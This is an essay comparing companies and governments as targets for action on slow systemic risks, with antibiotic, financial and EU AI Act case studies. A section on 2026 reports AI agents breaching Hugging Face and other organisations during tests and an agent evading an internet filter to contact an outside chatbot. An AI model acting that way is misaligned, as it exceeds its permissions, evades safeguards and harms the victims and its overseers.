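# Companies or governments: where to press for action on slow systemic risks

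## The choice between companies and governments as targets

A slow systemic risk is a danger that builds up over years from the combined conduct of many actors and can damage a whole system, such as the climate, a banking system or the stock of antibiotics that still work. People who want to reduce such a risk have to choose between trying to change decisions inside companies and trying to win laws, regulations, court rulings and treaties. Climate campaigners have faced this choice for decades, and people worried about advanced AI now face a version of it. One view is that companies are the better target because they decide faster than governments and adapt more easily. This view depends on several other claims besides the one about speed.

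### What makes a risk slow and systemic

The definition of a slow systemic risk has three parts. Harm accumulates, so no single year's addition looks alarming. Many actors contribute, so stopping any one of them leaves most of the harm in place. Each actor gains by continuing, even when all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

A firm can gain by continuing a harmful practice even when every firm would be better off if all of them stopped. In a group of ten firms, for example, each one that continues might save 5 units of money and cost every firm, including itself, 1 unit. A firm that stops gives up 5 and avoids 1, so it ends up 4 worse off whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore continue. Each saves 5 but loses 10, which leaves it 5 worse off than if all had stopped.

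If *n* firms continue, each of those firms gets 5 − *n*, and each firm that has stopped gets −*n*:

| Firms continuing | Result for each firm that continues | Result for each firm that has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | – |
| 9 | −4 | −9 |
| 7 | −2 | −7 |
| 4 | +1 | −4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A firm that stops alone drops from −5 to −9, while its nine rivals improve to −4. If enough firms stop, they do better than if nobody had. When six stop, for example, each of the six gets −4 rather than −5. But any of them could still gain 4 by resuming the practice, so something has to keep them from doing so.

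The example probably understates the temptation to continue, because it assumes that each firm bears a tenth of the harm it does. Much of the harm from carbon emissions, for instance, falls on outsiders or arrives decades later. A firm that bears none of the harm gives up the full 5 by stopping.

Slow systemic risks build up gradually, but the end may still come quickly. The International Risk Governance Council's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* summarises its work from 2011 to 2015. It covers risks that non-experts can hardly see at first but that may lead to a "critical transition", a shift of the whole system into a different state. Policy makers struggle with these risks partly because they don't become imminent until late.

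### Why AI falls on both sides of the line

Researchers argue that AI poses both sudden and slow risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, and an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse. She compares the accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have weakened institutions, and then a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off economic crashes, unrest and war.

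The other main account puts less weight on any trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people reasonably well in part because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to keep humans well off. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to rivals that hand decisions over to AI, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers risks falling behind states that don't. This repeats the ten-firm example, both among companies and among countries. A government can bind all the firms on its territory, but it faces the same problem with other countries, so the paper says that limits on AI will depend on international coordination.

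*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

All of these arguments are based on incentives, and nobody has yet measured the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues list the metrics they would want, such as the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The scenarios also have critics. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) says both accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines.

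Sudden and slow risks call for pressure on different targets. A single developer could cause a sudden catastrophe, so there are few people to persuade, but missing one of them could be fatal. Slow risks arise through everyone who adopts the technology, including employers, ministries and armies, most of which have never trained a model. Kasirzadeh likewise recommends different oversight for each kind. For sudden, or "decisive", risks, she wants centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For slow, or "accumulative", risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track strain across the banking system.

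### Who decides in each channel

The corporate channel means trying to change collective conduct by influencing decisions inside companies, an approach that overlaps with what the economist David Baron calls private politics. Boards and executives hold the formal power, but investors and staff also have leverage because a company needs money and people willing to do the work. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) surveys these actors and rates management as perhaps the most important, since managers set policies and build the review processes that put them into practice. One of its cases is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to classify drone video. Google's management pulled the company out in 2018 after press coverage and protests by its workers.

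Pressing governments means trying to change collective behavior through laws, regulators, courts or treaties. Legislators write statutes, regulators work out the details and enforce the law, and courts interpret it and sometimes decide whether it is valid.

The target of pressure can differ from the source of the final rule. In the Maven case they were the same, because workers pressed Google and Google changed its own conduct. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) quotes Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, on the boycott of Exxon Mobil over climate change. Gilding thought lobbying governments took forever and that companies could easily lobby back. He described a chain instead, in which motorists press petrol stations, station owners press the oil companies, and the oil companies press governments. Activists would then be pressing a company, but any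 resulting rule would be a law. Gilding also pointed out that Shell and BP Amoco had left an oil industry lobby that dismissed climate change. That change in corporate conduct matters mainly because it affects what legislators hear.

Regulators can also get companies to manage risks internally by threatening enforcement, offering safe harbours (protection from liability for firms that follow set practices) or issuing guidance, as Kasirzadeh notes in her survey of models for governing risk.

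In the ten-firm example, a firm that stops alone loses 4, but it gains 5 if a rule that stops all ten passes and holds. A company might therefore sincerely refuse to stop alone yet agree to support the rule, and a campaigner who only seeks promises from companies will miss that chance. Real companies will often be less willing to support such a rule. Some expect to bear little of the harm, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI developers already have a profit motive to oppose some forms of regulation.

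### Which risks suit which channel

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, roughly sorted catastrophic risks. He put AI and climate change on the market-oriented side, nuclear weapons and asteroid impacts on the government-oriented side, and biosecurity in between. He saw a role for philanthropy in all of them.

Baum argued that markets do limited good against any global catastrophe because the benefits of prevention go to people all over the world and to future generations, who are not paying customers. AI and climate change differ from the other risks because highly profitable activity by some of the world's largest corporations drives them. At the time, the five most valuable companies were four technology firms (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon) and an oil company, Saudi Aramco. Governments own the nuclear weapons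 and make the major decisions about them. They also play the central part in dealing with asteroids, where Baum believed they paid for most of the science. In the pandemic, pharmaceutical companies developed and made the vaccines, while governments supported the work and the distribution. Baum still saw a role for governments in AI and climate change, as regulators.

Sorting by who carries out the activity is a sensible start, but it groups together two quite different opportunities. Some changes pay for themselves. Baum mentions lower energy bills, housing near public transport, and current market demand for safe AI products, which may have some incidental benefit for the safety of more advanced systems later. Unlike the ten firms, a firm with such an opportunity loses money by continuing as before, so information may be enough to change its behavior. Other changes remain costly to the company.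 Baum's own work on how AI companies govern themselves, which he traces to his earlier research on climate policy, also aims to bring corporate conduct closer to the public interest. Once a company has made the profitable changes, influencing it further means persuading it to accept a loss or finding someone who will impose one.

### The argument for companies

The case for treating companies as the better target comes down to five premises:

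1. Companies decide faster than governments (speed).
2. Companies revise their policies more easily as knowledge changes (adaptability).
3. People outside a company can move it (access).
4. A few companies control enough of the harmful activity to matter (coverage).
5. The change lasts, and it does not block better laws (durability).

The fullest statement of this case comes from climate policy. Michael Vandenbergh, a law professor, and Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist, both at Vanderbilt University, defend private climate action at book length in *Beyond Politics* (2017). Their main argument is speed. They assume that the US government will pass no new climate law in the near term and that the Paris agreement of 2015 represents the most other governments will do before 2025. Private initiatives can go ahead meanwhile because they need no majority in Congress. Their article *Beyond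 Gridlock* (2019) estimates that private action could cut carbon dioxide emissions by roughly a billion tons a year between 2016 and 2025, enough for "a reasonable chance of buying a decade". *A framework for assessing the impact of private climate governance* (2020) argues more generally that political institutions face structural barriers to strong and rapid action that private initiatives may avoid.

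In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a study from the research institute RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) similarly argue that AI is advancing faster than policy and regulatory cycles, and that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time.

One argument for targeting companies is that they can adapt more easily than legislatures. *Beyond Politics* argues that legislatures lag behind scientific and public opinion for years, then rush through a statute after a disaster, and that the result is often inflexible. Its examples are Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic sites, which followed the contamination at Love Canal, and the Oil Pollution Act, which followed the Exxon Valdez spill. A company can take smaller steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in phases, and reviewed the social effects of each release before deciding whether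 and how to publish a more capable version.

The premise about access draws on the experience of activists who had tried pressing governments. Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network found companies more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures. When the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards, its director said it would go to customers instead. Baron and Diermeier report that many activists had come to think that public institutions were too easy to block.

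Pressing companies on AI looks most promising in its coverage, because a small number of private firms do most of the frontier research, or work on the most capable general-purpose models. In climate, the hope rests more on large buyers. Walmart, working with the Environmental Defense Fund, secured 20 million tons of emission cuts from its suppliers around the world, which Vandenbergh and Gilligan compare to almost half the emissions of the American iron and steel industry. Supply contracts can also bind firms in other countries without a treaty. However, the case for pressing companies assumes that the harmful activity stays stopped rather than moving to firms that have made no promise, a problem known as leakage.

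Durability involves two claims. The first is that a corporate change persists once made. Vandenbergh and Gilligan address the durability of government action instead, pointing out that a later president can undo an earlier one's climate regulations. The second is that private action does not reduce support for laws. They take that worry seriously and answer that if a government is unlikely to act anyway, private action has little to displace. That answer becomes weaker when a good law has a real chance of passing.

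The premises depend on one another. If the firms that decide quickly account for only a tenth of the activity, the other nine-tenths is unaffected, and a company's ability to act overnight doesn't help a campaigner who cannot reach it. The premises also support conclusions of different strength. Vandenbergh and Gilligan conclude modestly that companies can buy time until governments act, but that private initiatives cannot solve climate change and a national and international carbon price remains necessary. Cibralic and colleagues likewise present business and civil society as compensating for gaps in government action in some cases, and as informing or reinforcing public policy. The stronger conclusion, that campaigners should press companies rather than governments, requires comparing what a campaigner's next year of effort would achieve inside companies with what it would achieve in a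 legislature. Neither work makes that comparison in general terms.

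## How fast companies and governments act

A harmful practice declines only after someone notices the harm, someone decides to act, people carry out the decision, and the change reaches most of the activity that does the damage. Vandenbergh and Gilligan base much of their case for private climate action on speed, since a company can decide this year while Congress may not decide at all. But a company can decide years before a legislature and still not reduce the harm any sooner, because the later steps also take time.

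### Four stages of delay

The noticing stage ends when people with the power to act accept that a practice needs a response. Companies are at a disadvantage at this stage because they watch what affects their sales and costs, while much of the harm from a slow risk falls on outsiders and never shows up in company accounts. Governments often miss slow harms too, but they do employ people whose job is to look for them, such as epidemiologists and bank supervisors.

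A legislature, regulator or company has decided once it adopts a policy, but the policy is not carried out until the people it covers have changed what they do. That change can take an afternoon if the policy is to switch something off, or years if farms or factories need rebuilding first.

A law usually applies to a whole industry from the day it takes effect, although exemptions and weak enforcement can leave large gaps. A company's policy applies to that company and perhaps its suppliers, so other companies have to copy it before it covers most of the industry's activity, which may take years or never happen.

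### Why legislatures decide slowly

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains slow decisions by counting the people who can block them. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Some veto players get this power from a constitution, like the American president and the two chambers of Congress. Others are parties whose votes a coalition government needs to survive. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of these players rises or their views move further apart.

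Suppose a scale runs from 0 (no limits on a practice) to 10 (a total ban), and current law sits at 3. Three veto players have ideal levels of 5, 7 and 9, and each accepts any change that brings the law closer to its own ideal. The player at 5 accepts anything between 3 and 7, because 7 is as far from 5 as 3 is. The other two accept anything above 3. All three can therefore agree on any limit between 3 and 7.

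A fourth player at 4 would accept nothing beyond 5, halving the range of possible agreements. A fourth player at 2 would block every tightening because it already finds the law too strict. A fourth player at 8 would make no difference because it accepts everything that the player at 5 accepts. So the number of players matters less than whether one of them is satisfied with the current law.

A chief executive with the board's support may be the only veto player (someone whose agreement is required) on a question such as what chicken to buy, and can settle it in a meeting. This speed is an advantage, but it comes from needing fewer people to agree, and everyone outside the company remains free to carry on as before. A voluntary industry agreement can cover more companies, but it also adds veto players. If the agreement only holds when all ten large firms join, any one of them can block it,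 and a government with two legislative chambers and a president may be easier to persuade.

### Forty years of American rules on farm antibiotics

American regulators, European regulators and American companies have all tried to reduce the use of antibiotics on farms, so they can be compared fairly directly. Farmers give antibiotics to healthy animals to speed up growth and prevent disease. Each use favours resistant bacteria, which can spread to people. Each farm gains from faster growth but adds very little to the problem. The advocacy group Food Animal Concerns Trust reports in *Use of antibiotics in the U.S. Meat Industry Skyrocketed Last Year* that resistant infections number more than 2.8 million a year in the United States and kill more than 35,000 people. These figures cover infections of all origins, including human medicine.

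Governments recognized early that antibiotics in animal feed were a risk. A British government inquiry, the Swann report, warned about them in 1969, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up a task force the next year. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow joined an FDA advisory subcommittee in 1974. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *The men who knew*, the subcommittee warned two years later that low doses of penicillin and tetracycline in animals endangered human health. In August and October 1977, the FDA proposed to withdraw approval for all penicillin in animal feed and for most low-dose uses of tetracyclines.

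The proposals needed no new statute, so Congress had no formal part in the decision. Hog and poultry producers protested, as Public Radio Tulsa (2011) recounts, and critics called for more research. Before any hearing had taken place, Congress told the agency to put its plans on hold until further studies were done. The FDA (2011) traces this instruction to committee reports of 1978, 1980 and 1981, at least two of them on bills that set the agency's budget. A body that controls an agency's budget can therefore be a veto player even if it has no formal veto.

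The research didn't settle the matter. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that existing data could neither prove nor disprove the danger, and that the research needed to measure it might not be possible. In 1988 an Institute of Medicine committee found considerable indirect evidence of a hazard but no conclusive direct evidence. This difficulty is typical of slow risks. Because the harm is spread out and has many causes, opponents of action can always say it hasn't been properly detected yet, and the policy debate returns to the evidence.

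Formally withdrawing the approvals would have been slow even if Congress had not been in the way. Drug makers can contest a withdrawal in a legal proceeding, which, according to the FDA, had taken almost 5 years for the poultry drug enrofloxacin, 7 for the growth hormone DES and nearly 20 for a class of drugs called nitrofurans. In December 2011 the agency dropped the 1977 proposals and decided instead to ask drug companies to change their labels voluntarily.

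That method worked quickly. The FDA announced the final plan, Guidance for Industry 213, on 11 December 2013 and gave companies three months to reply. All but one soon committed in writing, according to WATTAgNet's *FDA says most animal drug companies on board with Guidance 213*. By January 2017 every affected company had complied, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Animal Drug Companies Fulfill Commitment to Change Antibiotic Labels* (2017). *Medically Important Antimicrobials in Food-Producing Animals After 1 January 2017*, by FDA staff, counts 292 affected drug approvals. Companies gave up 84 of them and placed the rest under veterinary control. Farmers could no longer use drugs important to human medicine to make animals grow faster, and most such drugs in feed and water required a vet's approval.

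The American government took 36 years to get from its first proposal to a final plan, and then three years to carry it out. The faster stage combined government and company action. The FDA pressed a small group of drug companies, which agreed partly because the agency had openly kept the option of forcing them. The resulting changes bound a far larger number of farmers, who had made no commitment.

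The delay may also have weakened the rules. The 1977 proposals would have ended most routine use of the two drug groups to prevent disease. The 2017 rules covered many more drugs but still let farmers give them to healthy animals to prevent disease if a vet agreed.

### The European ban

European governments started from the same British report as the Americans but ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in livestock eleven years earlier. Britain restricted penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters in 1971, and Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. The European Union banned one, avoparcin, in 1997 and four more in 1999. A 2003 regulation banned the rest from 1 January 2006.

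The Union adopted the 2003 regulation even though it had fifteen member states, which a simple count of veto players wouldn't predict. The member states decided by weighted majority, so no single one could block the ban, and several had already given up the practice and had little to lose from a common rule. Tsebelis's second factor, the distance between the players, explains the result better than their number.

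The ban still allowed preventive use, as the American rules later did. In October 2018 the European Parliament voted to limit preventive use too, starting in 2022, according to *FDA reports major drop in antibiotics for food animals* (2018) in CIDRAP News, published by an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Britain and several other European countries had also set targets for reducing use, which the FDA has not done. Antibiotic sales in 25 countries fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022, adjusted for the weight of the animals, according to the European Medicines Agency. Most of that fall came long after the growth promoter ban, so the targets and later rules probably caused much of it.

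### The pledges of the 2010s

American companies were late to act on antibiotics in meat. Chipotle, Whole Foods, Panera and a few others had sold meat from animals raised without antibiotics for years. But *With Tyson pledge, antibiotic stewardship is looking like the new normal*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), notes that none of the earlier pledges came close in scale to that of Tyson, the country's largest chicken producer. Medical Xpress' *Antibiotic-free meat gets a foothold in US* (2017) reports that the large companies began to act in 2014, under pressure from environmentalists and activist shareholders. Perdue and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A went first, and McDonald's, Walmart and Pilgrim's followed. Tyson promised "no antibiotics ever" for its own brand in February 2017.

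The first of the big pledges came 45 years after the Swann report and 37 years after the FDA proposed its restrictions. The wave of pledges also began within weeks or months of the agency's final plan. However quickly the companies moved once they started, they were slower than the government to treat the practice as a problem.

Carrying out the pledges took years as well. Chick-fil-A gave itself five years because its suppliers needed time to raise enough birds under the new standard. Retailers that promised to sell only cage-free eggs set similarly distant deadlines. But the chicken companies did make a large change. About 44% of American broilers (chickens raised for meat) grew up without antibiotics in 2017, up from 2.7% in 2012, according to US Department of Agriculture figures in Hoard's Dairyman's *A New Report from the Economic Research Service* (2019).

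Labels in shops changed much less. Page, Short and Sneeringer (2021) found in *The Market for Chicken Raised Without Antibiotics, 2012–17* that chicken labelled as raised without antibiotics rose from 1% to 9% of household spending on processed chicken, and from 7% to 18% of spending on chicken sausage. Restaurants presumably bought many of the other birds, which suggests that a few corporate buyers influenced farms more than shoppers reading labels did.

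The best evidence that companies' own decisions reduced antibiotic use comes from hatcheries, where producers used to inject antibiotics into eggs before the chicks hatched. The 2017 rules applied to feed and water, so they didn't directly restrict these injections. For *Antimicrobial usage in broiler chicken production in the United States, 2013–2021*, Singer, Schrag and colleagues (2023) collected records from companies that raise over 80% of American broilers. About 90% of chicks received hatchery antibiotics in 2013, fewer than 3% in 2019 and none in 2020 or 2021. The companies supplied the data voluntarily and the researchers published only totals, but the fall is too large for reporting problems to explain.

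In the same records, tetracycline use in broiler feed fell by 96% between 2013 and 2017. The rules did cover feed, so the cause of this drop is harder to identify. Experts interviewed for CIDRAP News' *US poultry data show big reductions in key antibiotics* (2019) credited both consumer demand and FDA policy, which some producers had anticipated.

### What happened to total sales

The FDA collects data on how much of these drugs companies sell for farm animals. The table shows sales relative to 2015, the peak year, which is set at 100. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from percentage changes the FDA has published.

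| Year | Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 79 |
| 2015 | 100 |
| 2016 | 85 |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 73 |

Sales of antibiotics for food animals rose every year from 2009 to 2015, even as the first big pledges came in. The entire decline happened in 2016 and 2017, just before and just after the new rules took effect, as CIDRAP News points out in *New FDA report shows more antibiotics being sold for food animals*.

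Antibiotic sales for chickens fell fastest in 2017, by 47%, which CIDRAP News links to the industry's consumer-driven shift. The pledges had mostly concerned chicken, but chickens accounted for little of the total. Sales for cattle and for pigs each fell by 35%, to 2.3 million and 2.0 million kilograms, while sales for poultry were only 268,000 kilograms. These figures imply that sales fell by about 2.3 million kilograms for cattle and pigs together and by at most 240,000 for chickens, or roughly a tenth of the fall across all three. Weight understates what the pledges achieved, because a hatchery injection contains very little drug yet exposed almost every chick in the country.

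The rules also had a gap. Sales of drugs labelled for growth promotion fell from 5.7 million kilograms to zero in a single year, but total sales fell by much less. CIDRAP News' *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* reports total sales of 6.1 million kilograms in 2023, which implies a drop of a little under 3 million in 2017. Around half of the purchases made under the old labels seem to have continued under new ones, presumably for disease prevention, since many of the drugs had been labelled for both uses.

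### How the pledges weakened

Tyson started cutting antibiotics in 2015. In 2023 it replaced its "no antibiotics ever" standard with a looser one, "no antibiotics important to human medicine", which allows drugs that only animals receive. Chick-fil-A announced the same change in March 2024, ten years after its pledge. CNN's *Chick-fil-A will stop using its "no antibiotics ever" label on chicken* attributes the change to a shrinking supply of suitable birds. Salon's *Chick-fil-A is ditching its "no antibiotics ever" label* (2024) lists Panera among the companies that loosened their standards. Perdue kept its policy, and critics quoted in Environmental Health News' *Big chicken producers roll back on antibiotic-free promises* take this as proof that Tyson could have done the same.

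These reversals did less damage to human medicine than the headlines implied. The looser standard still excludes the drugs that doctors rely on. According to Restaurant Business, much of the chicken on sale already met it because of federal and state regulation over the previous decade. Those rules stayed in place when the companies stepped back from their promises.

The FDA reports that sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals rose 16% from 2023 to 2024, after years of fairly stable sales. The rise reversed more than a quarter of the decline since 2015. Sales for chickens rose almost 80% from a very low base, but still made up only 4% of the total.

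The weaker pledges can't explain that rise on their own, because companies that follow the looser standard still exclude the drugs in question. The poultry industry blames infections that followed outbreaks of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory disease. Steven Roach of Food Animal Concerns Trust told CIDRAP News, in *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*, that he doubts disease could account for so large an increase. He blames the lack of reduction targets in the meat industry and the federal government.

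Farm records partly support the industry's account. The U.S. Poultry & Egg Association's *Antibiotic Stewardship Within U.S. Poultry Production* (2025) puts hatchery antibiotic use in broilers at under 1% in 2024, so that reduction has lasted. Penicillin use in broilers' drinking water fell by more than 64% from 2013 to 2019 and then rose by 27% by 2024, an increase the association attributes to a skin disease. About 45% of turkeys still received antibiotic injections in the hatchery in 2024, down from 97% in 2013, so the success with chickens did not carry over fully even to a neighbouring part of the same industry.

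Overall, the companies faced far less obstruction than the FDA in making their decisions. But they began decades later, took longer than the agency to carry out their decisions, and barely affected drug use in cattle and pigs, which receive more than four-fifths of the drugs.

### The EU AI Act and the pauses of 2026

Companies compare much better with governments on speed when the risk is AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had lacked, and adopted the act in the spring of 2024. It entered into force that August. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

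The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will take even longer to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, so the EU took eight months to postpone part of an Act that it had taken three years to adopt. Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI within a single year, so legislation does not always take five years.

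OpenAI and Anthropic both changed course within weeks in the summer of 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. It then suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

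OpenAI made its next decision faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within five days the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

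No legislature could have acted this quickly. The companies could decide quickly because few people had to agree, and they could carry out the decision quickly because they were stopping something on their own computers. Unlike Chick-fil-A, which had to wait for farmers to raise different chickens, OpenAI didn't have to wait for anyone else.

The companies did less well at noticing the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, and the company made them public at the end of July. Although these were break-ins with victims and computer logs, it took weeks or months for the public to learn who was behind them.

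A slow harm is even harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans will gradually lose influence as companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems, and no log will record when this has gone too far. Companies paused after acute incidents that they could trace to their own models and that embarrassed them and exposed them to investigators. The pauses are good evidence that an AI developer can stop quickly when it has an urgent reason of its own, but very weak evidence that it would stop for a harm that builds up over ten years across the whole economy.

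Each pause also applied to only one company and lasted as long as that company chose, while the AI Act applies to every provider that sells a covered system in the EU, wherever it is based. Five years is a long time in AI, but it isn't directly comparable with five days, because the first figure is for a rule that covers a market and the second is for one firm's decision about its own work.

### When governments move fast

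Governments can also act within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury asked Congress for 700 billion dollars to rescue the banking system. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, but the Senate passed a revised version on 1 October. The House approved that version on 3 October, and the president signed it the same day. Before the end of the month the Treasury had put more than 100 billion dollars into large banks.

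The rescue needed approval from the House, the Senate and the president, the same veto players that any American statute faces. Congress agreed to it in about two weeks because the panic had made doing nothing worse. In the earlier example, a player at 2 blocks any tightening while the law sits at 3. If a crisis makes the existing arrangement as bad for everyone as a 0 on the scale, that player will accept anything up to 4, and all the players can agree on a change.

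A slow risk makes the status quo only a little worse each year, so a veto player who is content with it can stay content for a long time. In finance, the US government was slow to address a growing risk but quick to respond to a crisis. Banks spent years building up weak mortgage loans and short-term debts before Congress acted, and Congress then approved a rescue 18 days after Lehman failed. Lawmakers took until July 2010 to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to stop such dangers from building up again. Regulators took until December 2013, more than five years after Lehman's failure, to finish the Volcker rule, a central limit on the conduct that had made banks fragile. The rule restricts banks' trading for their own profit.

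Governments can also move quickly when a single official has the power to act. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, the large computing sites that AI developers depend on. This kind of decision, like a chief executive's, requires consulting few people and takes effect immediately, but it can affect every developer that needs an approval. It is also as easy to reverse as a company's pause. Campaigners who focus only on legislatures will overlook governors, regulators and ministers who already have the power to act.

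### Where companies are faster

The claim that companies act faster than governments is strongest for making decisions. A company usually needs fewer people to agree than a legislature does, and nothing in the antibiotics or AI cases suggests otherwise. The gap narrows when an official can act alone, and it can disappear in a crisis. It is widest for slow systemic risks like these, where someone with a veto finds the status quo tolerable. The FDA, for example, took 36 years to get from its proposal to its final plan.

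Whether companies or governments carry out a decision faster depends on what has to change. A developer can halt its own training run in a day. A restaurant chain that has to rebuild its supply may need five years, and the FDA's label changes took three years once they were agreed.

Companies are not generally quicker than governments to notice slow harms, and with antibiotics governments noticed several decades earlier. Companies are also no faster at changing most of a harmful activity, unless a few of them control it or their rivals have reasons to follow. Someone who presses a company because it can decide within days should therefore ask who has already established the harm and what share of the activity will have changed five years later.

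## Adaptability: revising a policy and keeping to it

Vandenbergh and Gilligan also favour private action because a company can revise its policy as knowledge changes, while a legislature may leave an outdated statute alone for decades. Companies can certainly revise policies easily, as Tyson and Chick-fil-A did when they loosened their antibiotics pledges without a legislative vote. But few campaigners would count those changes in companies' favour, so the argument depends on what adaptability means.

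### What adapting to a risk requires

Adaptability helps only if someone learns that the current policy is wrong, someone is able to change it, and the change reduces the risk. The usual argument for pressing companies is only about the ability to change. A company that revises its policy every year may still fail to notice what is wrong with it, or may revise it mainly to save money.

Many large companies have not publicly acknowledged the risks of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of these risks, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%. The companies that did acknowledge risks mostly wrote about familiar ones such as discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and privacy. Almost none mentioned the concentration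 of power in whoever controls advanced AI, or competition that pushes developers to neglect safety. Both are slow, collective risks that a panel of 272 experts had put among the most severe.

Silence is weak evidence of ignorance, since a company may understand a risk but prefer not to say so publicly. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't publicly traded. But outsiders can't correct a company's view of a risk if they don't know what that view is.

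Governments can change this by requiring companies to report. When Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. The law made companies measure their emissions and let investors see the results, but it set no limit on emissions.

### Flexibility against commitment

A company that can revise a rule quickly can also drop it quickly when it becomes expensive. Suppose an industry has 100 safety rules. Over five years, new evidence shows that 20 of them are mistaken, while another 30 are still sound but have become costly to follow. If companies can revise the rules freely, they correct the 20 and abandon the 30, which leaves 70 sound rules in force. If nobody can revise the rules, all 80 sound ones remain in force, along with the 20 mistaken ones.

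Rigid rules do better in that case. With the numbers swapped, so that 30 rules turn out to be mistaken and 20 become costly, flexible rules do better, by 80 to 70. If a mistaken rule does about as much harm as a missing one, the freedom to revise helps only when more rules are mistaken than become tempting to drop.

AI raises both numbers. The technology changes quickly, so a rule written for today's models may make little sense in two years. Competition is also intense, so many sound rules are costly to the company that follows them. Any firm in the ten-firm example would be tempted from the first day to drop a rule against the practice.

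Other companies also need to know whether a promise will last. If all members of an agreement can withdraw without notice or penalty, they have little reason to rely on each other.

Ideally, someone would correct the 20 mistaken rules and keep the 30 costly ones. That person would need good evidence about the risk and no stake in the cost of compliance. Managers usually have the evidence, but their company also pays the cost. Regulators don't pay it, but they often know less and have to get their information from the companies.

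### Which way companies adapt

If companies tended to adapt in ways that lower a risk, those with the most to lose from climate change should be cutting emissions fastest. Xia Li of London Business School and Caroline Flammer of Columbia University tested this with data on listed American companies from 2002 to 2021. They describe the study in an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

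Li and Flammer measured two kinds of exposure. Physical exposure is a company's vulnerability to hazards such as floods, heatwaves and water shortages, as scored by the data provider Trucost. Transition exposure is the danger that new laws, technologies or customer tastes pose to a polluting business. They approximated it by multiplying a company's total emissions by the ratio of those emissions to its sector's average. A company that emits 10 million tons in a sector that averages 5 million scores 20, while an average company in that sector scores 5.

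They then identified the companies' adaptation measures from climate disclosures, and their political activity from lobbying records, positions on state bills and chief executives' donations. To assess efforts to reduce climate change itself, they used changes in emissions intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) and the companies' climate targets.

Companies with more physical or transition exposure reduced their emissions intensity by less and were less likely to adopt ambitious targets. Physically exposed companies spent more on protection, such as strengthening buildings or finding additional suppliers. Companies with high transition exposure lobbied more against climate legislation. Some also announced general climate targets, but they tended to avoid more demanding ones such as net zero.

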